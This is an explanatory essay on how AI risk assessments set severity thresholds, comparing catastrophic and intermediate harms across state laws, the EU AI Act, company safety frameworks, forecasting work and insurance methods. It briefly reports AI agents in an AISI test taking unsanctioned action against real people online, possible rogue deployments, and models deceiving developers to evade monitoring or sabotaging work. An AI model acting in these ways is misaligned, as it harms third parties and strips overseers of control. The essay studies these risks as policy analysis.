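# Choosing harm thresholds for assessing AI risk: catastrophic versus intermediate harms

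## What a severity threshold is and where it enters a risk assessment

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with a system, how likely that is, how bad it would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. The companies that build the most capable AI models do this under their own safety frameworks. The European Union, California and New York have begun to require it by law, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

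No risk assessment can cover every bad outcome, so assessors need a rule for which ones to include. The usual rule is a severity threshold, the level of harm at or above which an outcome counts. A chatbot that gives someone the wrong train time, for example, does too little harm to be included. The threshold may be measured in deaths, money, or something harder to count, such as damage to democratic institutions.

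A high threshold counts only catastrophic harm, the most severe kind, but definitions of "catastrophic" vary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves the word for events that affect roughly 10% of the world's population but still allow recovery. California's law sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage. The two headcounts differ by a factor of about 16 million, so the word is unclear without a number. Intermediate harm covers less severe outcomes, including both actual damage of moderate size and events on the way to a catastrophe.

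### The steps of an assessment

Risk managers ordinarily set the threshold before they look for risks. ISO 31000, the international standard, begins with "establishing the context". The NSW Government's *Chapter 5*, an Australian public-sector guide that follows the standard, includes in this stage setting the criteria for judging how significant a risk is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the later stages as they appear in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A developer identifies risks, assesses their likelihood and severity, and decides whether the level of risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process.

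An assessor chooses which harms count, describes how the system could lead to them, estimates how likely that is, compares that likelihood with a limit, and acts on the result. For example, a company whose new model is good at finding software flaws might count only incidents that cost at least a billion dollars.

That choice shapes the list of threat models. A threat model describes how an AI system could lead to harm, including who acts, how the model helps them, and what they target. If the threshold is a billion dollars, the company's analysts will write about attacks on a power grid or a national payment network. They will leave out a gang that extorts one mid-sized firm at a time, however many firms it attacks. If the threshold is ten million dollars, the gang may become their main focus.

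The next step is to estimate likelihood. Anterola and colleagues break a cyberattack into stages that must all succeed, and multiply the chances. In an invented example, an attacker has a 50% chance of getting in, then a 40% chance of spreading through the network, then a 30% chance of doing the intended damage. The whole attempt succeeds 6% of the time, and a model that doubles the chance of spreading doubles the chance of overall success. A larger outcome usually needs more stages, or harder ones, and there is less evidence about them. Data on much smaller losses are plentiful. The FBI's complaint centre recorded 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, an average of about $19,000 per complaint, which is far below a billion dollars.

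AIGI, an Oxford group that works on AI governance, wants numerical estimates wherever modelling is possible, because they measure the risk a system poses and don't just establish that a harmful ability exists (AIGI, 2025). For some risks, the error bars are unacceptably wide, so AIGI uses structured scenarios instead. The severity threshold determines which events an assessor has to estimate numerically, so it also affects how often scenarios are needed.

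Then the assessor compares the estimate with a limit, which has to suit the severity threshold. A 1% yearly chance of a billion-dollar incident is much more serious than the same chance of a ten-million-dollar one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and answered again. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. Catastrophic harm included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across the 10% mark. They also doubt that the descriptions at each level are equivalent. For example, a permanent authoritarian regime is in the same top band as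 a million deaths, but might belong nearer a hundred million.

The last step is deciding whether to act. The trigger is the finding that obliges a company or government to do so, and it need not match the severity threshold. For example, a company may care only about attacks that cause at least a billion dollars in damage, but still require safeguards once a model reaches a test score that it would reach long before it could help with such an attack.

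*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the harmful outcome and its threshold as the first thing a test of dangerous capabilities should measure. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) on whether its models were capable of scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that this argument concerned "severe harm" but never formally defined it. The examples given were persuasion, self-proliferation and cyberoffence, which are capabilities of a model rather than harms to people. The reviewers would have expected something like the patient outcomes in a medical safety case or the injury scales that car engineers use. In other work, Google DeepMind had deliberately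 left the exact threshold open because it held that society should decide what counts as severe. That seems a fair reason for a company not to settle the question alone, but readers still can't tell which outcomes the argument rules out.

### Four quantities that share a name

People in AI policy use "threshold" for several quantities and misunderstand each other as a result. The *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is a convenient guide to most of these quantities.

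A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used to train a model. Anyone with the training records can check it, but more computing power does not always mean more danger. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that calls for further safeguards, such as being able to give a novice significant help in making a biological weapon. Companies mostly use this kind. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine company policies. A risk threshold is a limit on the combination of likelihood and severity that a company or society will accept. It is the most direct measure of what people care about, but the Forum considers it hard to use reliably because estimates of likelihood and severity are so uncertain.

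Suppose a company's risk threshold is at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills 1,000 people or more. The severity threshold is "1,000 people or more". It specifies which outcomes to assess, but not how likely they are allowed to be. Not every risk threshold includes a severity threshold, since a company could instead cap the total harm it expects from incidents of all sizes.

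The Forum also lists outcome-based thresholds, which start from a scenario with an unacceptable outcome and measure how much a model would help someone reach it. The scenario is a threat model, and calling its outcome unacceptable is a judgement about severity.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), whose method Anterola and colleagues follow, use risk modelling to inform where capability thresholds should go: an assessor works out how much harm a given ability would add, and sets the threshold where that harm stops being tolerable. Company practice is looser. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025 refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's "High" level describes what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anterola and colleagues observe that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing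 Google DeepMind's. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's framework scores 0% for stating its risk tolerance as a numerical severity and a numerical probability. Such capability thresholds still depend on a judgement about severity, but outsiders have to guess what it is.

### Harm as a curve

Insurers have worked with rare, expensive events for a long time, and their vocabulary carries over. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) has a small invented example, a coast that at most one hurricane strikes in a year:

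| Hurricane | Loss | Chance per year | Chance per year of that loss or more (rounded) | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 5 | 15,000,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 45,000 |
| Category 4 | 8,000,000 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 48,000 |
| Category 3 | 5,000,000 | 1.1% | 2% | 55,000 |
| Category 2 | 3,000,000 | 3% | 5% | 90,000 |
| Category 1 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 9% | 40,000 |

The exceedance probability is the chance, over a stated period, of harm at or above a given level. In this example, the chance of losing 5 million or more is 2% a year. The exceedance curve plots this probability for every level of loss, and here it falls from 9% at 1 million to 0.3% at 15 million. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, which is the total of the last column, 278,000 a year. It also equals the area under the exceedance curve for the year's total losses. No single year costs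 278,000, because about nine years in ten cost nothing and the rest cost a million or more.

Using a severity threshold means reading the curve at one point. An assessor who sets the threshold at 8 million learns that the chance is 0.9% but learns nothing about the smaller storms, which account for 185,000 of the 278,000. Harm from AI may not be distributed as in this toy table, but any single threshold loses information in this way, and which of two AI systems appears riskier can depend on the threshold chosen.

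People often leave unstated whether a severity threshold applies to a single event or to a year's total losses. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) uses an example of four imaginary years. The first has a single loss of 100, the second has none, the third has losses of 500 and 300, and the fourth has a single loss of 100. If the threshold is 600, no single event reaches it, but the yearly total does in one year out of four. California's billion-dollar figure applies to a single incident. The estimate of about $500 billion for world cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues use is an annual total, and they caution against treating the per-incident and annual figures as the same kind of quantity.

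### Added harm and total harm

Criminals broke into computers before language models existed, so an assessor must decide whether to measure absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk includes all the harm in which an AI system plays a part, while marginal risk is only the risk the system adds to what would exist without it. To estimate marginal risk, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and by the harm per success for each type of attack. They do this with and without AI, then subtract the second result from the first.

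A hypothetical example shows how this interacts with the severity threshold. Without AI, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at some type of fraud, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $1 billion. With AI, they make 15,000 attempts and 3% succeed, which raises the total to $2.25 billion. That total is the absolute figure, and the marginal figure is the increase of $1.25 billion. Both exceed a threshold of $1 billion per year, but neither counts under a threshold of $1 billion per incident, because no single fraud costs more than $5 million.

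Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and the right baseline is disputed. The Frontier Model Forum describes two options and treats the choice between them as open. A company can compare its model with the tools available in a fixed past year, as Anthropic did with 2023 and OpenAI with 2021 in their frameworks as of May 2025, or with the tools available now. If the baseline moves and each new model is only slightly more helpful than the last, the total danger can grow a lot without any one assessment registering it. A fixed year avoids this problem but becomes less realistic as time passes.

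### Two senses of intermediate harm

A mid-scale harm is real damage to people or property that falls below the catastrophic threshold in use. For example, a cyberattack that costs $200 million is well below California's $1 billion threshold, and it counts as "severe", one level below catastrophic, on the scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts.

A precursor event is a step on a pathway to catastrophe that may itself hurt nobody. One example is an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself over many steps, running somewhere without its developer's permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". METR judged that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments,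 though not the means to make them highly robust.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could solve a hacking exercise, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet. The agents had permission to run but overstepped it, so the case falls short of a rogue deployment in METR's sense. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the investigation has not found any resulting real-world harm. An assessor who counted only damage would therefore have had almost nothing to record.

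People who want assessments to cover "intermediate harms" may have either sense in mind, and an argument for one does not automatically apply to the other. The $200 million attack has victims, which is reason enough to care about it whether or not it signals anything larger. The case for covering an unauthorised agent that has hurt nobody depends instead on the causal claim that such events are steps towards something much worse. That claim could be true of unauthorised agents and false of expensive cyberattacks.

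Assessors have taken three broad positions on where to set the severity threshold. Some would count only catastrophic harms, because they think scarce attention should go to the outcomes that are hardest to recover from. Others would also assess intermediate harms, either because these matter in themselves or because they are warning signs of larger ones. Others reject any single cut-off and would estimate harm across the whole severity scale.

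## The thresholds that laws, companies and forecasters use

Some of the lowest thresholds are in American state law. *California SB 53* (2025), enacted that September, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". New York adopted California's definition of the term for its RAISE Act through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Some companies use the statutory definition and others write their own. OpenAI has done both, in its *Preparedness Framework* and its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

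Researchers usually set the threshold much higher. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed a range in their book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance that a tenth of humanity would die within five years. The UK government grades emergencies of every kind in its National Risk Register. The table lists the numerical thresholds as of late 2026, roughly from lowest to highest.

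| Who | Harm that counts | Single incident? | Period | AI's part in the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss | Yes | None | "Materially contribute", through listed kinds of conduct |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Yes | None | Same as California |
| OpenAI, for legal compliance | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or loss | Yes | None | "Materially contribute" |
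| UK National Risk Register, top level | More than 1,000 deaths | One scenario at a time | Two or five years | Any cause |
| OpenAI, own policy | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Not specified | None | "Meaningfully increase" the risk |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, or between $10 billion and $10 trillion | One catastrophe | None | Any cause |
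| Saeri and colleagues, top level | More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion, among other outcomes | Assessed risk by risk | Five years | Any of 24 AI risks |
| 2022 forecasting tournament | 10% of humanity, about 800 million people | Deaths within five years | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Separate question for AI |

California's figure includes serious injuries, so an incident that kills nobody can reach it. Neither world war would have reached the tournament's threshold, since even World War II killed only about 3% of the people alive at the time.

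### Where the 50 people and the billion dollars came from

State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt at a California law was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. The "critical harms" it covered were chiefly mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. The bill did not say how many casualties counted as "mass". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records his objection, which concerned the bill's lack of an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" rather than its harm threshold.

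Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which by July covered risks of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The money figure was double that in his earlier bill, and a headcount had replaced "mass casualties". At a hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, asked Wiener where the hundred came from and remarked that it "seems like a lot". An amendment of 5 September cut the number to 50.

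The San Francisco Public Press, in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, tried to find out why the bill had changed, but Wiener's staff would not discuss individual edits. Erik Mebust, the senator's communications director, said officials had to make AI companies understand the consequences of large-scale incidents, and "We had to pick a number." The findings at the start of the statute give no reason for either figure. Fifty looks like a political compromise, and nobody seems to have claimed that it marks the point where harm becomes catastrophic.

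Oddly, the lower casualty threshold widened the bill while nearly every other change narrowed it. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists about a dozen concessions to opponents. For example, the legislature dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, dealt with "critical harms", meaning 100 or more people dead or seriously injured or at least a billion dollars of damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace its whole text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how she and the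 sponsor, Alex Bores, settled on a mixture of the two. That mixture included California's threshold of 50 people. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The two states' figures therefore match because of bargaining and the wish for uniform rules, not because two legislatures independently arrived at 50.

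The figure may also stay unchanged for a long time. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk". In New York, the office in charge of the law can recommend changes to any part of it in annual reports that start in 2028.

### Conditions besides the number

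A disaster can pass the number and still not count. In California, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
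- evades the control of its developer or user.

The developer must also "materially contribute" to the harm by working on, using or releasing the model, but the statute does not define that phrase. The legislature excluded harm from information that people could get elsewhere in much the same form. It also excluded lawful activity of the federal government.

Two of these conditions got stricter between July and September. The July draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the final law covers a cyberattack only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, the definition excludes an attack in which a gang directs a model step by step to bring down a payment network, even if it does $3 billion of damage. The July draft also added up the harm from a whole "scheme, or course of conduct", so one ring's many small frauds could have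 reached a billion dollars together. Under the final wording, each fraud is probably a separate incident.

The CrowdStrike accident of July 2024 shows how much the conditions matter. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how a faulty update from the security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. No AI was to blame, but if an AI agent had shipped the same update by mistake, it would have caused severe harm by the paper's working definition, which is more than $1 billion of losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. It probably wouldn't count under California's law, because an honest mistake is not a cyberattack, a crime or an escape from control. It wouldn't count under OpenAI's policy either, which requires losses about a hundred times larger.

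Thresholds also differ in the kinds of loss they count. California's law counts damage to property or loss of it, but not a fall in the value of shares. OpenAI's policy counts "economic damage", which plainly includes a day's lost sales. A court might have to decide whether lost sales are a loss of property under California's law.

Neither state gives a time period or a probability. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", so one developer could consider the coming year and another the whole time a model is in use.

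Both states have a second, much lower threshold for reporting. A "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control that injures one person, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if somebody gets hurt as a result. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially higher catastrophic risk. That last case requires no injury, so the laws already cover one kind of precursor event. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. California's July draft would have covered any theft of weights, even without an injury.

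### The European Union's definitions

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must be able to spread at scale, and may come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of people harmed or amount of financial loss, and the harm need not come from one incident. A slow campaign to manipulate voters could therefore qualify under the Act, but would not obviously fit California's law.

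The Act's definition of a "serious incident" is closer to California's reporting threshold. The incident can be a single death, serious harm to one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The AI system can lead to the harm "directly or indirectly", which is a looser link than a material contribution.

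The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, asks each signatory to define its own risk tiers and does not set a number of deaths itself. METR quotes the code as requiring these tiers to be "measurable" and "defined in terms of model capabilities". A company can meet both requirements without specifying a number of deaths.

### What companies mean by "severe" and "catastrophic"

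OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most precise threshold that any leading developer has written itself rather than copied from a statute. OpenAI says it set "a high bar" so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. This supports a high threshold but doesn't explain why the threshold is thousands of people rather than hundreds.

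The high bar affected which risks OpenAI tracked. In 2025 the company dropped persuasion from its framework because, it said, risks of this kind "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). The blogger was unconvinced and pointed to the top persuasion level in the previous version, which described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their own interest. A model like that seems capable of severe harm.

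OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's law and the EU's code. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release suits the problem better than testing beforehand. The new framework's threshold is close to California's, but it mentions only "fatalities" and not serious injuries. OpenAI (2026) still describes the older framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. So the company uses two severity thresholds, which differ by a factor of at least 40 in people harmed and at least 200 in financial damage.

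Anthropic has deliberately avoided defining catastrophic risk with a number. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, it said it uses the term in its "plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition". Its examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, repeats this and leaves the legal thresholds to separate compliance documents, which Anthropic says keeps the policy focused on the risks it prioritises most. That is a fair reason to leave out California's threshold, but Anthropic could have given a number of its own.

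The policy comes closest to a numerical threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where the concern is consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". That pandemic has killed more than seven million people by official counts. For sabotage by AI systems, Anthropic measures harm by how much the sabotage raises the odds of a later catastrophe, so a precursor event can be assigned a severity even if it hurts nobody. The *Risk Report* gives the example of models that make a global catastrophe 50% more likely, and treats the expected harm from this as about half that of the catastrophe risk itself.

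Anthropic accepts the statutory figure as a basis for law. In June 2026, it recommended that a federal law define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53 (Anthropic, 2026).

Google DeepMind aims its framework at "severe" harm and, as described earlier, has left society to decide what that is. It has called severe harms "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", which would be a very high threshold if taken literally. Its threshold for help with weapons counts only harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. The framework's announcement (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which the company updated in April 2026, still refers to "severe risks".

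Meta defines catastrophe by listing outcomes. Its *Frontier AI Framework* dealt only with catastrophic outcomes, and it counted the spread of known "medium-impact" biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skills as one of them. Many assessors would call this a precursor event, because nobody has died at that point. To reach the highest threshold, however, a model had to "uniquely enable" the scenario, not merely make an attack easier. In April 2026, Meta announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework keeps the term "catastrophic outcome" and still designates which outcomes qualify.

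xAI has changed its wording twice in less than a year. In August 2025, xAI (2025) concentrated on requests that posed a real risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. California's bill had the same two figures that summer. In its December framework, xAI (2025) included the definition that California had since enacted. The following June, xAI (2026) used the EU's vocabulary, with "severe or systemic harm" that may affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In xAI's case, at least, the definition seems to have followed the law.

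Vague wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on how well they define the risk they will tolerate, and all of them got less than 25%, often because words such as "severe" had no measurable conditions attached. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and a breach is harder to prove when the framework doesn't define "severe". In *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that are just starting out, METR offers "thousands of deaths or the equivalent of billions of dollars of damage" as one possible definition and acknowledges that definitions vary.

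### Researchers and risk registers

Bostrom and Ćirković were writing about asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. They thought that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, as in a major earthquake, was too little to count as a global catastrophe, and that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, as in an influenza pandemic, was enough. They deliberately left the range between these vague because they saw no need yet for a precise cut-off. That was reasonable for a book surveying a field, but forecasters need questions with definite answers.

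The 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of at least 10% of the people alive at its start. Its organisers also asked separately about human extinction and about particular causes, including AI. The official COVID-19 death toll was about a hundredth of the catastrophe threshold. Because the threshold is a fraction of humanity, the number of deaths needed to meet it rises as the population grows, unlike California's fixed threshold of 50 people.

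The top level of the scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts starts at about a million deaths, which is between these two. The UK's National Risk Register has much lower thresholds because the government uses it to plan for floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks as well as for the very worst events. The highest of its five levels is for events that kill more than 1,000 people. An accident that killed 51 people would be at the third level, but could count as catastrophic in California.

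MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has five levels too, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic", and applies them to 13 kinds of harm, including psychological harm and harm to people's ability to know what is true. A language model assigns the ratings from reports of real incidents. It rates each incident separately, so the tracker misses harm that builds up over many events, such as the gradual loss of jobs.

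## The case for assessing only catastrophic harm

Some people would consider only catastrophic harms in assessments that can stop a company from releasing a model. They rarely think that smaller harms are unimportant, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say they deal with those harms elsewhere.

### Irreversible harm

Engineers have made flying safer largely by finding the faults that cause crashes and fixing them in the rest of the fleet. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that people cannot learn this way from a disaster that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, because they would have no chance to apply the lesson. They have to assess the risk of such a disaster in advance, whereas with smaller harms they can make some mistakes and correct them.

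The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that some harms could be instantaneous or irreversible once they start, and that these typically come without adequate warning signs. A developer may then have no time to react.

Irreversibility is different from size, however. One person's death is irreversible, but a country can recover from a trillion-dollar financial crash. Society would also recover from an accident that killed 51 people, and would probably learn from it, so this argument doesn't support California's threshold. Defenders can reply that the goal is to protect society's ability to correct its mistakes. That is a good reply, but it changes what an assessor should look for. A permanent authoritarian regime would count even if it killed few people. So would the kind of AI sabotage that Anthropic worries about, which leads to "irreversibly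 and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe".

### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument for treating extinction as special is the philosopher Derek Parfit's. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population;
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater".

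Parfit's reason was the future that extinction would prevent, and he would be wrong if only deaths mattered. Today the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and killing the survivors would add about 80 million. But the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Survivors of the 99% war could rebuild and make use of that time, while the 100% war would leave nobody to rebuild. Matthew Rendall, of the University of Nottingham, cites an estimate that the 100% war would be "something like a million times worse".

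Parfit thought that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians judge outcomes by total happiness, and most possible happiness lies in the future. The other group cares little about that total but values science, art and progress towards a just world, where the greatest achievements are probably still to come. The argument has much less force for anyone who thinks an outcome is bad only if it is bad for people who exist anyway. On that view, extinction is terrible because of the deaths, so a war that kills 99% of people is nearly as terrible.

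Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about public opinion, using a middle outcome that killed 80% of people instead of 99%. They asked people to rank the three outcomes, then asked those who had put no catastrophe first and extinction last which step was bigger. Some people saw a changed version of the question. The table gives the share who chose the step to extinction.

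| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody dies | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Humans die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Humans die, and survivors' descendants would have a very long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

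So Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and his co-authors think this is because people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The large effect of a short reminder fits that explanation. The last row is weaker evidence for Parfit's own view, because that version told people how good the future would be. Someone who expects a mediocre future could reasonably answer differently.

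For a risk assessor, the comparison supports a threshold at extinction, or at something equally permanent. A threshold of 50 deaths, a million deaths or a tenth of humanity puts the 99% war and the 100% war in the same category, and Parfit's point was that the 100% war is far worse. The comparison still leaves an assessor reason to consider harms short of extinction, since they could prevent recovery. If the survivors of the 99% war had a 10% chance of never recovering, the war's expected cost to the future would be a tenth of extinction's, and on Parfit's view even that would be far worse than the deaths themselves. Parfit also didn't think that large harms make small ones trivial. Earlier in the book, he argues that one more person in extreme agony is always just as bad, however many others are suffering.

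### Where most of the harm is

Even someone who gives extinction no special weight might find that the worst outcomes account for most of the expected harm. Rendall reports that Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion in 2004 and called this very conservative. The figure comes to less than $100,000 for each person alive at the time. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected harm would still be $60 billion a year, more than three times the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024. An assessor who could cover only one of these harms should therefore cover extinction.

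The weak point is the assumed probability of 1 in 10,000 per year, which nobody can measure. At 1 in 100,000, the expected harm falls to $6 billion and the ordinary crimes matter more. A large enough loss can also make almost any precaution look worthwhile, however far-fetched the danger. Defenders can answer that leaving a risk out treats its probability as zero, which is harder to justify than a rough estimate. Experts have also given higher estimates. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk whose median estimate was 6% this century from all causes, well above 1 in 10,000 per year.

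The public doesn't seem to reason this way. Coleman's team found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% before prevention became society's top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%. Americans ranked extinction sixth out of eight issues, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. A 10-to-15-minute course in expected-value reasoning did not change how much people prioritised it. Yet when the researchers asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. The surveys can't show that the arithmetic is wrong, but they suggest that a government that assessed only extinction would have trouble explaining its choice to voters.

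### Who deals with smaller harms

Defenders of a high threshold see no need for AI risk assessments to cover harms that the law already addresses. A company that sells a dangerous product can expect lawsuits, and a person who uses a chatbot to commit fraud can go to prison. The Frontier Model Forum describes safety frameworks as an addition to developers' broader risk policies, for risks that conventional methods may not handle. It compares this with nuclear energy, finance and national security, where managers separate ordinary risks from those that need exceptional precautions.

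Anthropic divides the work similarly. Its Safeguards research includes child safety, self-harm and users' delusions. Other staff track how AI affects jobs or watch for its use in cyberattacks. The company's risk reports concentrate on catastrophes.

The split makes good economic sense. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the value of what it has to lose. A company with $50 billion of assets could in principle pay for $40 billion of damage. If it caused $5 trillion of damage, its victims would get back about 1%, and the other 99% of the damage would give its managers no financial reason to be careful. After an extinction, there would be no courts. Ordinary law therefore does least to deter the largest harms, so somebody has to prevent them in advance.

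The Forum also mentions a political advantage. Countries broadly agree that the most extreme risks are bad, and international law already addresses some of them. Views on other AI risks can depend more on culture.

The case for assessing only catastrophic harm depends on someone dealing with the smaller harms. Criminal law can punish an extortion gang only if the police can find it, and the developer whose model helped the gang may never pay anything. Anthropic lists the teams that work on lesser harms but doesn't state how much of each harm it would accept. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) found it "odd, even now" that the company's August 2026 report left cyber risks out of its core threat models. He understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thought Anthropic had to deal with them in practice.

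A defender would reply that if policing or liability law has gaps, governments should fix the policing or the law. Including fraud in a catastrophe assessment would not give the police more capacity to investigate it. That is true, but it doesn't help the victims if nobody fixes the gaps, and a developer often knows more than the police about how criminals use its model.

### Looking closely at a few risks

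Anthropic argues for focus in the "Threat model criteria" appendix of its February 2026 report. It thinks that extra attention to a few risks will produce sturdier safeguards and analyses than "spreading ourselves thin" over many, and that some of the results will apply to other risks.

A narrow assessment can go into detail. The report analyzes eight separate pathways for sabotage by AI systems. It also reports that an AI monitor reviewing the work of coding agents caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks in one early test. Detail like this lets outsiders look for mistakes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined another part of the report and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up AI research before automating it completely. The report's narrow focus did not prevent this error, but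 it made the error easier to find.

Somebody still has to choose the few risks. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, thinks safety frameworks are most useful for risks with four features:

- **Heightened marginal risk.** The model makes the danger greater, and is not just an equally good substitute for a search engine.
- **Severity and scale.** The result could be severe harm to many people, or economic damage of tens of billions of dollars.
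- **Credibility.** There is a believable pathway to extreme harm, even if it is unlikely.
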